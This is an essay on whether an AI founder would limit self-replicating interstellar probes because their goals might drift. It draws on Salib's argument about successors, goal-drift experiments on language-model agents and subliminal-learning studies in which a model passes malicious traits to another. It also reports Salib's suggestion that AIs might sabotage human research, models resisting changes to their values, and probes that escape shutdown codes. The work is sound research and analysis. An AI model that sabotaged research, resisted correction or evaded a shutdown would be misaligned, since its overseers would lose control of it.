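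They then looked for weaker assumptions, one of which gives the agent a kind of faith that its later decisions will be the best available. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that if the agent slightly misjudges its future choices, the guarantee weakens by no more than a proportionate amount. But the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or the agent may always have some reason to rewrite itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research project, also mentions a limited result for agents that, like all real machines, cannot finish every calculation that would help them.

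Even a complete theorem would solve only part of the founder's problem, because something else could still change an agent that has no wish to change itself. Demski and colleagues also caution that a desirable property rarely persists alone, because the argument for its persistence relies on other properties that must persist too. The probes that disagreed about the ice moons, for example, would have to keep both the instruction to spare living things and the same understanding of what life is.

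Probes that only duplicate an existing design avoid most of these difficulties. The founder has to be satisfied with the design only once, before launch, and a parent that makes an exact copy doesn't need to verify anything new about its child. Tipler's probes would lose that advantage because he wanted them to accept new designs after launch. A founder that can settle the galaxy in three generations could forbid redesign during settlement and lose very little. Over the next billion years, the ban would become a serious disadvantage, because its colonies would still be using the original technology while any rival that allowed redesign kept improving.

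## Salib's argument about successors and tests of goal change in language models

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would not build a cleverer successor, because they could not tell whether it would keep their goals. He was writing about AIs on Earth, but this fear resembles the one Bradbury attributed to superintelligences in 2001. In Salib's version the danger comes from the successor's greater ability, so it would exist even if the two machines were in the same place.

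Salib borrowed three premises from the usual case that advanced AI threatens humans. An AI at any level of ability can have almost any goal. Almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intended, is hard. None of these premises requires the maker to be human, so if they give people a reason to fear building a more capable AI, they give an AI the same reason.

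### Why a successor might want something else

Salib's example is a paperclip maker, AI1, that builds a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 orders AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may start with the steel in AI1's own hardware. Trying to give AI2 the same goal as AI1 may not protect AI1 either, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. An AI2 trained to maximise its own paperclip output would do best by getting rid of AI1, which competes with it for metal.

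AI1 could avoid this by having both systems work for a single shared score. Salib thought this could still fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so picking up every key helped it earn more rewards. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. Similarly, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. AI2 might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. AI1 would regard this as a disaster, even though AI2 would earn a higher score than AI1 ever did.

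AI1 cannot simply write its real goal into AI2. The goal is spread over billions of numbers in a neural network, and AI1 may be no better than its human makers at reading it.

An AI must also notice the danger in time. Salib considered the six orders in which an AI could gain three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. In three of the six, the AI can align its successors before fear would have stopped it, so it improves itself without pausing. Salib thought an AI would most likely recognise the risk first and learn alignment last. Seeing that a successor might have other goals takes less skill than designing the successor, and there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that also shares its maker's goals. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least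 if the AIs had any influence over it.

Salib accepted that an AI which had solved alignment could improve itself safely, so this is an argument for delaying expansion. An AI that worked on alignment for 10,000 years before launching its first probe would have waited a millionth of the galaxy's age. Fear of successors could prevent expansion through the galaxy only if alignment stayed unsolved for hundreds of millions of years, or if AIs also feared unmodified copies of themselves.

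### Exact copies and improved successors

Goal misgeneralisation happens during training, which exact copying doesn't involve. A probe that carries an exact copy of its founder's mind therefore starts out with the founder's real goal, even if nobody can tell what that goal is.

Salib considered this case and had two doubts. First, large groups of agents, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members did not want. Second, if AI1 wants to maximise the metal that AI1 itself bends, a copy is a competitor from the start. Yudkowsky had made the same point about self-centred goals in 2004, and Salib expected such goals to be common. The second doubt is more serious, but it is weaker between stars. Two copies that each want to bend metal have little to fight over while one has the Sun's asteroids and the other has those of a star 5 light-years away.

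A copy is also no more capable than the original, which limits L, the harm that a drifted lineage does to its founder in the earlier launch test. Salib's AI2 could do a great deal of harm because it is smarter than AI1 and is on the same planet, but a newly launched copy has neither advantage.

Long separation narrows the difference between a copy and AI2. A copy working alone has to learn, and if it does so by retraining its own network, each retraining carries the risk that Salib described. Suppose it retrains once a century, with a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its goals each time. After 10,000 years, it has a 90 per cent chance of still having its founder's goals. After a million years, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. By then it may also have redesigned itself, which would make it much more like AI2 than like a copy. Running faster might be enough to change its goals. Salib noted that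 a human mind running very fast on a computer would face different choices from the slow original and might come to have different priorities.

However, the copies should be as wary of successors as the founder is. If they refuse to redesign themselves for fear of what they might become, they will stay closer to the original, so the founder can launch them with more confidence. An AI that accepted Salib's argument could therefore find it safer to expand by plain copying than one that didn't.

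### Replies to Salib

Salib posted a shorter version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where one reader pointed out that many improvements wouldn't change how an AI thinks. It could install faster processors, add memory, or attach a calculator or a search engine. The more capable AI might then be able to prove that deeper changes were safe. Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but thought that they would also add less and that it is hard to be certain which ones they are. These modest improvements may be enough for a founder of probes, because a mind that could already design a working probe would gain a lot from a star's worth of extra hardware without changing how it thinks.

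Another reader suggested making copies that last for only one task and are forbidden to copy themselves, so that every copy stays within one generation of the original. That could work well for research at home, but it rules out self-replicating probes. A founder could at most launch copies directly at distant targets.

A third asked why the AI needed a successor when it could change itself in small steps, test each one, and return to a backup if one failed. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not return to the backup. He is right if the changed AI makes the decision. The founder could leave that decision to an unchanged version, as the designs for locking in goals do, but that version might struggle to overrule a cleverer one.

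Competition is also a problem, because here too a single exception would defeat restraint. Salib hoped that AIs could cooperate better than people do, because they might show one another their code, predict the behaviour of exact copies of themselves, or simply be few in number. He also suggested that they might sabotage human research to keep people from building something better. These methods suit a handful of AIs on one planet. An AI dealing with another civilisation would have to trust code from an alien design, sent 1,000 years ago by a system that may have been replaced since.

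The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite view to Salib's. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Both sides accept that benefit but disagree about how often it would outweigh the risk of ending up with a different goal. The answer probably varies from one AI to another. An AI with a simple goal might find it easier to check that a successor shares it, in which case the AIs least deterred from improving themselves would be those with crude goals, such as making paperclips.

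The predicted pause remains untested. When Salib first posted the paper, in May 2023, GPT-4 could explain why an AI might fear its successor but was not very good at AI research. Axios later reported Anthropic's view that AI systems might soon design, build and train more capable ones on their own (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). No plateau has appeared, but people have been directing the work, and Salib was predicting what AIs would do if they could choose. Understanding the argument does not seem to be enough to make an AI act on it, because models that can explain the danger still help with AI research when asked.

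### Goal drift in a simulated trading job

In Salib's argument, AI1 knows its goals and keeps them. Researchers have begun to measure how far this is true of language models, the systems behind chatbots, when they work as agents, taking actions over a long period.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a fund in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, a set of instructions that stays in the model's input throughout, gave each agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available stock served one goal or the other, so an agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. Each step of the simulation was one quarter of trading.

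Arike and colleagues then pressured the agents without ordering them to change course. An agent told to cut emissions might read news of more profitable competitors, or emails from investors worried about their returns. Other messages distracted it with unrelated technical questions. Once it began to drift, it received approving news stories meant to encourage it. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent put into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put into them under pressure. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum.

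The wording of the instructions made a large difference. After 30 quarters with a prompt that simply told the agents to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. When the goal was to cut emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Messages that appealed to an agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands, so some of the drift may have come from values the models already had.

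In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. A founder in Hanson's race might similarly tell colonists to spread first and start on the real project later. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers then watched the agent for another ten quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, although after the longest first phases it sometimes kept a small amount of stock it should have sold. All four models were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A colony with the same weakness might use its new factories for the founder's project but leave the old ones building probes.

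A record of 240 runs without a failure is good for a fund manager, but it is weak evidence that a line of probes would be reliable, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 80. Researchers would need about 87,000 runs without a failure to show that a model met the earlier limit of about 1 in 29,000.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instructions did not explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with gibberish, drift increased with the amount of gibberish. The agents apparently tended to continue whatever pattern of behaviour they had seen, although Arike and colleagues called the evidence only suggestive. The system prompt contained the goal word for word throughout, so a vote among stored copies would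 not detect this kind of drift.

### Drift inherited from an earlier agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strongly worded prompt, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Each new agent had the same system prompt, could see everything its predecessor had done, and played ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and its smaller relative GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini spent 32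 quarters on a temporary goal before the handover, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

This is a problem for the regular resets in the lock-in designs. The newer models were in the position of a freshly reset AI, and several picked up the drift by reading their predecessor's records.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would adopt a new goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed its system prompt to tell it to cut emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, either because they failed to detect the change or because they weighted their own past behaviour more heavily. Tipler wanted to send new instructions to probes after launch, but a probe that behaved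 like these two models might keep following the old ones.

Such weaknesses would be hard to detect with a quick test. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at obeying the system prompt when a user openly contradicted it, yet it was one of the most likely to inherit drift. The setting also mattered, as most models recovered from a predecessor's drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Menon and colleagues thought this might be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. If so, a probe would be at greater risk of drift, because its job is harder than either.

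### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In those experiments, the models' networks stayed the same and only their input text changed. Training one model on another's output changes the trained model's network. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such training can pass on traits that the output does not mention, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before. The same method can transmit harmful behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong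 and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a teacher told to misbehave, and 29.55 per cent of the student's answers were malicious.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they had started from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this more closely with the small open models Pythia and OLMo. It compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher with no special preference.

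| How teacher and student were related | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

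*The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.*

Some transfer therefore occurs between unrelated models, but it is usually slight. This pattern is bad for a founder, because probes built from one description start with identical networks and would be the best possible teachers and students for one another. If one probe drifted and then sent the others data to learn from, the drift could spread even if the data were only about asteroid orbits.

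The risk might fall as the lineages grew apart. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. A student could learn this skill by training on noise if it had started from the same weights as its teacher, but this transfer stopped as the weights drifted. Lineages that had been learning separately for long enough would then be fairly safe from one another's hidden traits, but they might also differ in most other ways by that time.

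The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. With the right settings, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent. Without the standard system prompt used in training, the share was only 12.9 per cent. The transfer depended heavily on the size of the small add-on network they trained (a LoRA), and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they retrained a whole Pythia model.

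What the student inherits is less clear. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier experiments used only teachers that liked the thing in question, so they could not show whether the student had learned to like it or only to bring it up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own. A founder that wanted to pass on its goals this way could not count on them being inherited accurately.

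### Whether error correction would prevent these changes

None of the models in these experiments had the safeguards that a founder would presumably give its probes, such as keeping goals in a locked store, putting decisions to a vote, or referring hard cases to an unchanged version. Some of the failures look fairly easy to prevent with such safeguards. For example, a second agent that had seen the goal and the current state of the fund, but none of the history, might catch an agent that was continuing a bad pattern.

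Changes that arrive through training are harder to handle, because a checksum would flag every probe that had learned anything. Liu and colleagues had some success by measuring how far the student was moving towards the unwanted trait and penalising it for moving outside a set range. This cut malicious answers from 29.55 per cent to 6.45 per cent, but they had to know which trait to look for. Checking training examples one by one would not have helped much, because how strongly an example favoured the trait only weakly predicted the effect of a single update. The connection became clear only after 200 steps of training, when they compared whole groups of examples.

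A far more capable AI might avoid the problem by storing its goals separately, but nobody knows whether anyone can build a very capable mind that way. The experiments also show no clear trend to extrapolate from. When Arike and colleagues used the plain profit prompt, the stronger models drifted further than the weaker ones, but the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested hardly drifted until they had to continue from another model's mistakes.

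The deterrence hypothesis also requires an AI that regards drift as undesirable. There is some evidence for this, since language models have sometimes tried to stop people from changing their values without being prompted to. But an AI can object to being changed and still be willing to make copies that might change later. Researchers could test this by offering a model more resources if it delegates a task to copies of itself, telling it how often such copies drift, and seeing whether it delegates less when the rate is higher. They could then offer it error correction in exchange for some of those resources. If the model accepted and went on delegating, it would be treating drift as undesirable but would not be deterred by it.

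## Bans and limits on replication proposed by Hanson and Ivliev

A founder that cannot fully trust its error correction could still reduce the danger by having fewer descendants, or none. Hanson's 1998 model predicted who would win a race between colonies. He later considered whether a home world would allow such a race, and argued in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a strong central government might well ban colonies.

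### Why a government might ban colonies

Hanson expects humans to have a strong world government within a few centuries, because the groups that enforce shared rules have been growing since humans lived in forager bands. Many futurists already want such a government to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Some fear that unchecked evolution might eliminate consciousness from future agents. Hanson thinks these problems will become more pressing once artificial life dominates, because natural selection will then work much faster.

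Independent colonies could undo this management. A colony could let its population explode or its values drift, and its industries might outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of whoever runs the central government. Hanson therefore expects the authorities either to ban colonies or to try to control them tightly. Control would be difficult, because a colony can't wait decades for approval of every decision, and colonists can't take part in government as equals without slowing it enormously. One of Hanson's readers added that a governor and garrison 25 light-years away, with replacements generations off, would have little reason to obey.

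A single lasting failure could also undo every success. As with the 1,000 hostile fragments in the earlier example, 1,000 colonies that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping control give a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the government would have to cut each colony's chance to 1 in 100,000. With a colony at each of 100 billion stars, each colony's chance would have to be 1 in 10 trillion. These calculations assume that colonies fail independently. If they all relied on one control system with a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of any escape would stay at 0.1 per cent, but the flaw would let all 1,000 escape.

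A ban needs to work in only one place, but for a very long time. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, it would probably fail within 700,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it could have a yearly risk of failure of no more than about 1 in 1.4 billion. Another reader pointed out that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever.

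Hanson calls civilisations "grabby" if they expand aggressively and fill space with their descendants. A civilisation that had banned expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one. He estimates that such a meeting is roughly a billion years away and doubts that the prospect would influence the authorities much. A government that cared 1 per cent less about each century than about the one before would give practically no weight to anything a million years ahead.

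Hanson does not expect every civilisation to impose a ban, since he is confident that grabby ones exist far away. He suggests that if any UFOs are alien craft, their makers have probably kept up a ban for millions of years and have come to stop humans from expanding. But a civilisation that sends enforcers to other stars must trust them far from home, and each enforcer adds to the risk of the lasting failure that the ban was meant to prevent.

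### Bringing resources home

A government could also use other stars without settling them. Arb Research's *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes missions that build mines and power plants at another star and send the resources home. The missions must be unable to found a self-sufficient settlement, or trustworthy enough not to. Arb Research claims that no government in the Solar System could rule a colony beyond the nearest few stars, so it would lose control of any resources it left to colonists. Keeping everyone at home would also prevent the wars between distant civilisations that Torres feared.

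Arb Research concedes that using the resources where they are would be more efficient. The energy lost by shipping fusion fuel depends on speed. Accelerating a kilogram of hydrogen to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes less than a hundredth of the energy that fusing it would release, and stopping it takes about the same again. At a tenth of the speed of light, starting and stopping the hydrogen would use more energy than fusing it would release. A government could therefore ship fuel slowly with little loss, but a cargo from 1,000 light-years away would take 100,000 years to arrive, so the plan makes sense only if the government expects to last that long.

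It also suits some goals better than others. A government that wants power gains nothing from a colony it can't govern. One that wants as many happy lives as possible might do better to send settlers who share that aim, although it might still stay home for fear that their descendants' values would change. The post acknowledges that the values of the government's own successors might change too. When a commenter suggested that values might be locked in permanently, the post's author agreed that this would make settlement more attractive.

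The harder problem is that the plan works best with machines that replicate. Arb Research finds harvesting missions particularly attractive if they can copy themselves and move on to further stars. Such harvesters would be self-replicating probes, and selection would favor those that send less home. If a harvester sends home nine-tenths of what it mines and builds copies with the rest, a mutant that sends nothing home has ten times as much material for copies. If the mutant were 1,000 light-years away, the government would still be receiving earlier shipments 100,000 years after it stopped sending them.

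### Stone's case for governing first

Hanson's government fears losing control of its colonies, whereas Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, fears that one colony will destroy all the others. It might use self-replicating machines that hunt for life, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being physically possible. To Stone, self-replicating machines seem certain to be possible, and 75 per cent likely to be able to end a galactic civilisation.

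Any one star system could start such a disaster, so Stone argues that one is almost certain to happen eventually. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over a billion years, a civilisation with a billion settled systems would have to limit each system's yearly risk to 1 in 10^20.

But a small risk adds up to near-certainty only if it doesn't shrink fast enough. If the whole civilisation faced a 1 per cent risk in its first century and half as much in each century after that, the total for all time would stay below 2 per cent. Stone hopes that good enough governance could bring the risk down, and wants a ban on interstellar travel until it exists. The governing system would have to:

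- spread with the settlers or ahead of them;
- be impossible to overthrow or evade;
- know every route to a galactic disaster or to suffering on an astronomical scale;
- observe any activity that might lead there;
- have the power to stop it;
- absorb or cooperate with any alien civilisations that emerge.

Stone says that the three requirements about knowledge, observation and power basically describe God, and that meeting them might take a superintelligence. Such a system would also have to keep its own goals unchanged at every star for billions of years. A founder able to build it could probably also build faithful colonies and would have much less reason to wait.

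Stone's argument does little to explain the Fermi paradox either. Stone expects that aliens, if they exist, will trigger a disaster sooner or later whatever humans do, so waiting protects a civilisation most if it is alone. But if it is alone, the sky would be empty even without restraint.

Stone points out, however, that faster ships could catch up with an early, slow mission. If a probe leaves at 1 per cent of the speed of light and a ship follows 1,000 years later at 10 per cent, the ship overtakes it about 11 light-years from home. A founder that sends slow probes on long flights can therefore still change its mind after launch, as long as the probes don't start making copies before the ship reaches them.

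### Whether one AI would have the same reasons

Several of these reasons weaken when a single AI is in charge. Unless its goals include status, it has none to lose, and it need not care whether a colony outcompetes its factories. It may also give the far future as much weight as the present, in which case the eventual meeting with a grabby civilisation would be a reason to expand.

The fear of drift carries over better, but an AI has remedies that a human government lacks. It can send exact copies of itself with several stored copies of its goals, while a government can choose promising settlers and hope that their grandchildren agree with them. An AI also has no rebels to stop, so it needs a ban less and can maintain one more easily.

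The AI is more like a government if it runs its solar system through many subordinate minds, which could have goals of their own. It also resembles a government if it wants power over resources for itself. In that case, like the power-seeking government in Arb Research's proposal, it would gain little from a colony it could not control, even if the colony faithfully served its other goals.

### Popov and Ivliev on what a rational AI would want

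A ban would be unnecessary if nobody wanted to expand. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI might remove the desire to expand. As civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, they hand more of their major decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading through the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would find the project unattractive.

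Popov's argument that an AI would stay home lowers V, the value of a successful expansion in the earlier launch test. It leaves L, the harm from drifted descendants, unchanged, so it doesn't have to explain why descendants would turn hostile. But it holds only if nobody has a better motive for expansion than prestige, and if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, almost any goal gives an AI a use for more resources. Even prestige is not irrational in itself, since an AI that served people who wanted a galactic monument would have a reason to build one.

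Ivliev accepts that AI might suppress prestige projects but argues that an agent's goals determine what is rational for it. An AI that wants to preserve life and knowledge has good reason to keep backups at other stars, since one disaster can destroy everything kept in one place. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* describes this as simple risk management. Ivliev adds that civilisations need not share values, so a few are likely to want backups even if most don't.

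He thinks the backups will take few resources once a civilisation reaches "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning industry away from its home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar panels at Earth's distance from the Sun would collect that much energy in about nine hours.

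This leaves out losses at launch and the energy needed to stop, and 10 kilograms is very little for a machine that must build others from rubble. But a civilisation that could capture most of its star's light would still have enough energy to launch a much heavier probe. One second of the Sun's output equals the kinetic energy of more than 80 million of Tipler's 1,000-ton probes at that speed, so the energy required would give such a civilisation little reason not to send probes.

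### Two or three copies per probe

Sagan and Newman wanted civilisations to refuse to build replicating probes. Ivliev replies that the danger of uncontrolled copying is a reason to control it, and that a cautious AI would make copying slow, limited and open to inspection. In his scenario, the founder launches one probe a year until it has sent one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. Each successful probe then makes two or three more from local materials, and the total reaches between a million and a billion within a few million years.

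Ivliev calls this bounded growth, in contrast to an infection. But two copies per probe is still exponential growth. If 10,000 probes double their number each round, they pass a billion after 17 rounds. Only a rule that ends the copying can prevent an 18th round, however few copies each probe makes. A mutant that lost the rule would soon outnumber the rest, even if it never made more than two copies at a time.

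### Adding drift to Ivliev's condition

Ivliev gives a condition for when backups are worth having:

pV > c

V is the value a civilisation places on its own survival and on its knowledge and biological heritage, p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would wipe it out without backups, and c measures the resources the backups need. V and c must be in the same units, such as shares of everything the civilisation has. Since c is tiny, almost any risk at home justifies a backup.

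The condition has no term for drift. It assumes that a backup can save the civilisation or be wasted, but never that it can do harm. With q as the chance that a backup keeps its founder's goals, and L as the loss if it doesn't, the condition becomes

pqV > c + (1 − q)L

A low cost is no longer enough to justify sending a backup. If c is close to zero and a drifted backup would destroy everything the founder values, L equals V, and sending the backup is worthwhile only if its chance of drifting is roughly less than p. A founder with a 1 per cent chance of disaster at home should then not send a backup with more than about a 1 per cent chance of drifting. If a drifted backup would do only a tenth of that damage, the limit rises to about 9 per cent.

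The revised condition also limits the number of backups, because each extra one adds less safety than the last but just as much danger. Suppose the founder has a 1 per cent chance of disaster at home, and each backup has a 50 per cent chance of surviving until it is needed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on the founder and destroying everything. The first backup removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. Each also adds 0.1 points of risk, so the founder should stop at three. If a hostile backup would do a hundredth as much damage, the founder should stop at nine.

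Fear of disaster at home is therefore a good reason to found a handful of colonies, but a poor reason to found Ivliev's million. His other motives include studying living worlds up close, which could justify visiting many more stars, but the observatories sent there would not have to copy themselves.

### Whether the founder could shut its probes down

Ivliev says the founder would retain "termination authority" over every probe. If that were true, L would be close to zero, because the founder could switch off any lineage that went wrong.

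The delay before the founder's order arrives is a serious problem only at long range. If a probe 100 light-years away develops a fault, the order arrives at least 200 years later. It travels by radio, so the probe's descendants can't outrun it. At 50,000 light-years, the delay is 100,000 years. By then, a runaway lineage moving at Tipler's pace would have spread 2,500 light-years in each direction and reached tens of millions of stars. The founder would also need a signal that every one of its probes could receive.

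Those probes would also have to respond to the shutdown signal, and a mutation that removes the limit on copying might remove the shutdown code too. Repeated signals would make this worse through selection, by removing the probes that respond and leaving their stars to any that don't. Chen and colleagues also warned that a shutdown code could leave damaged probes dependent on consuming others.

A safer design would make every probe stop unless it kept receiving permission to continue. A broken antenna would then end a probe's lineage instead of freeing it from control. But this design would fail as a backup, which has to keep working after its home is gone. Shutdown orders also put backups at risk. Ivliev's list of possible disasters at home includes wars and failures of AI, and an enemy that captured the home system could also capture the shutdown codes and use them to delete every backup.

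The founder could instead station inspectors among the probes. Ivliev proposes local audits of this kind. An inspector 5 light-years from a faulty probe could get an order to it within ten years of the fault, even if nobody at home was still alive. The inspectors' own goals would have to stay the same for as long as they watched the probes, and a design flaw shared by inspectors and probes would go unnoticed.

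### What each limit gives up

| Option | What the founder gives up | How it fails | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probes | Every other star, and all backups | A disaster at home, or one breach of the ban | At most one altered star |
| Probes that cannot replicate | Industry at other stars | Probes wear out one by one | Small objects, mostly inactive |
| A fixed number of generations | Stars beyond the last generation's range | A faulty counter lets copying continue | Probes throughout a limited region |
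| Resources brought home | Efficiency, and a long wait for deliveries | Harvesters keep what they mine and make more copies | Mined systems and a very hot home system |
| Unrestricted copying | Any say over distant descendants | Drift, predators and races between lineages | Machines at nearly every star |

Probes that cannot replicate would be enough for many purposes. If each weighed 10 kilograms, 100 billion of them would weigh a billion tons, about as much as an asteroid 1 kilometre across. Their combined kinetic energy at 1 per cent of the speed of light would equal about a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output. A factory in the home system could build them all in a million years by making 100,000 a year. Goal drift in one probe could not spread to others, because none would have descendants. However, many probes would have to work after millions of years in flight, and they would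 leave the stars unused.

Limiting replication to a fixed number of generations would still let the founder use self-replicating probes. The founder would give up very little if it launched probes directly to distant stars, but if they spread in steps of 5 light-years, three generations would get no further than 15 light-years from home. The generation counter must also be extremely reliable. Over 100 billion copyings, its failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 140 billion, the same limit as for predator probes.

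An AI's choice among these options would depend on its goals. If it wants only to survive, a few backups are enough, and if it wants observations, it can send probes that never reproduce. An AI that wants to transform the galaxy would achieve almost none of that with either option. It would do better with a few generations of probes that make very long flights. It could then still spread across the galaxy and get most of what unrestricted copying offers, with far fewer chances for its goals to drift.

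### Which limits would leave a quiet sky

A founder that sends no probes could still be easy to notice. If it surrounded its own star with computers, as Bradbury imagined, the star would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. A civilisation that imported energy from 1,000 similar stars would have to radiate 1,000 times as much heat from one small region, though astronomers might mistake the region for a giant star surrounded by dust.

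Ivliev expects a successful expansion to be hard to see, because small probes that use little power and rarely communicate produce almost no waste heat. He notes that an infrared survey of galaxies found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight. Universe Today concludes that such a result doesn't mean the galaxy is empty. Ivliev thinks that quiet probes should have reached the solar system by now if anyone had been able to send them long ago, and concludes that probably nobody within reach ever was. But he also says that searches for alien objects near Earth remain underdeveloped, and probes this hard to see could have been missed, so the lack of sightings is weak evidence that none are here.

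Limits on replication could also leave the solar system outside every expansion, as with Benford's territories. If ten civilisations each stopped at a billion stars, about 1 per cent of the galaxy, and their regions were randomly placed, the Sun would have about a 90 per cent chance of lying outside all of them. With 1,000 civilisations, it would almost certainly lie inside at least one.

The probes would also have to stay quiet. If a billion probes each built a replacement every 10,000 years, they would build 100 trillion replacements in a billion years. Storing nine copies of the instructions in each probe would guard against random errors, but not against a fault common to all nine. If such a fault had a one-in-a-million chance of removing the limit on copying each time a probe was replaced, about 100 million runaway lineages would begin.
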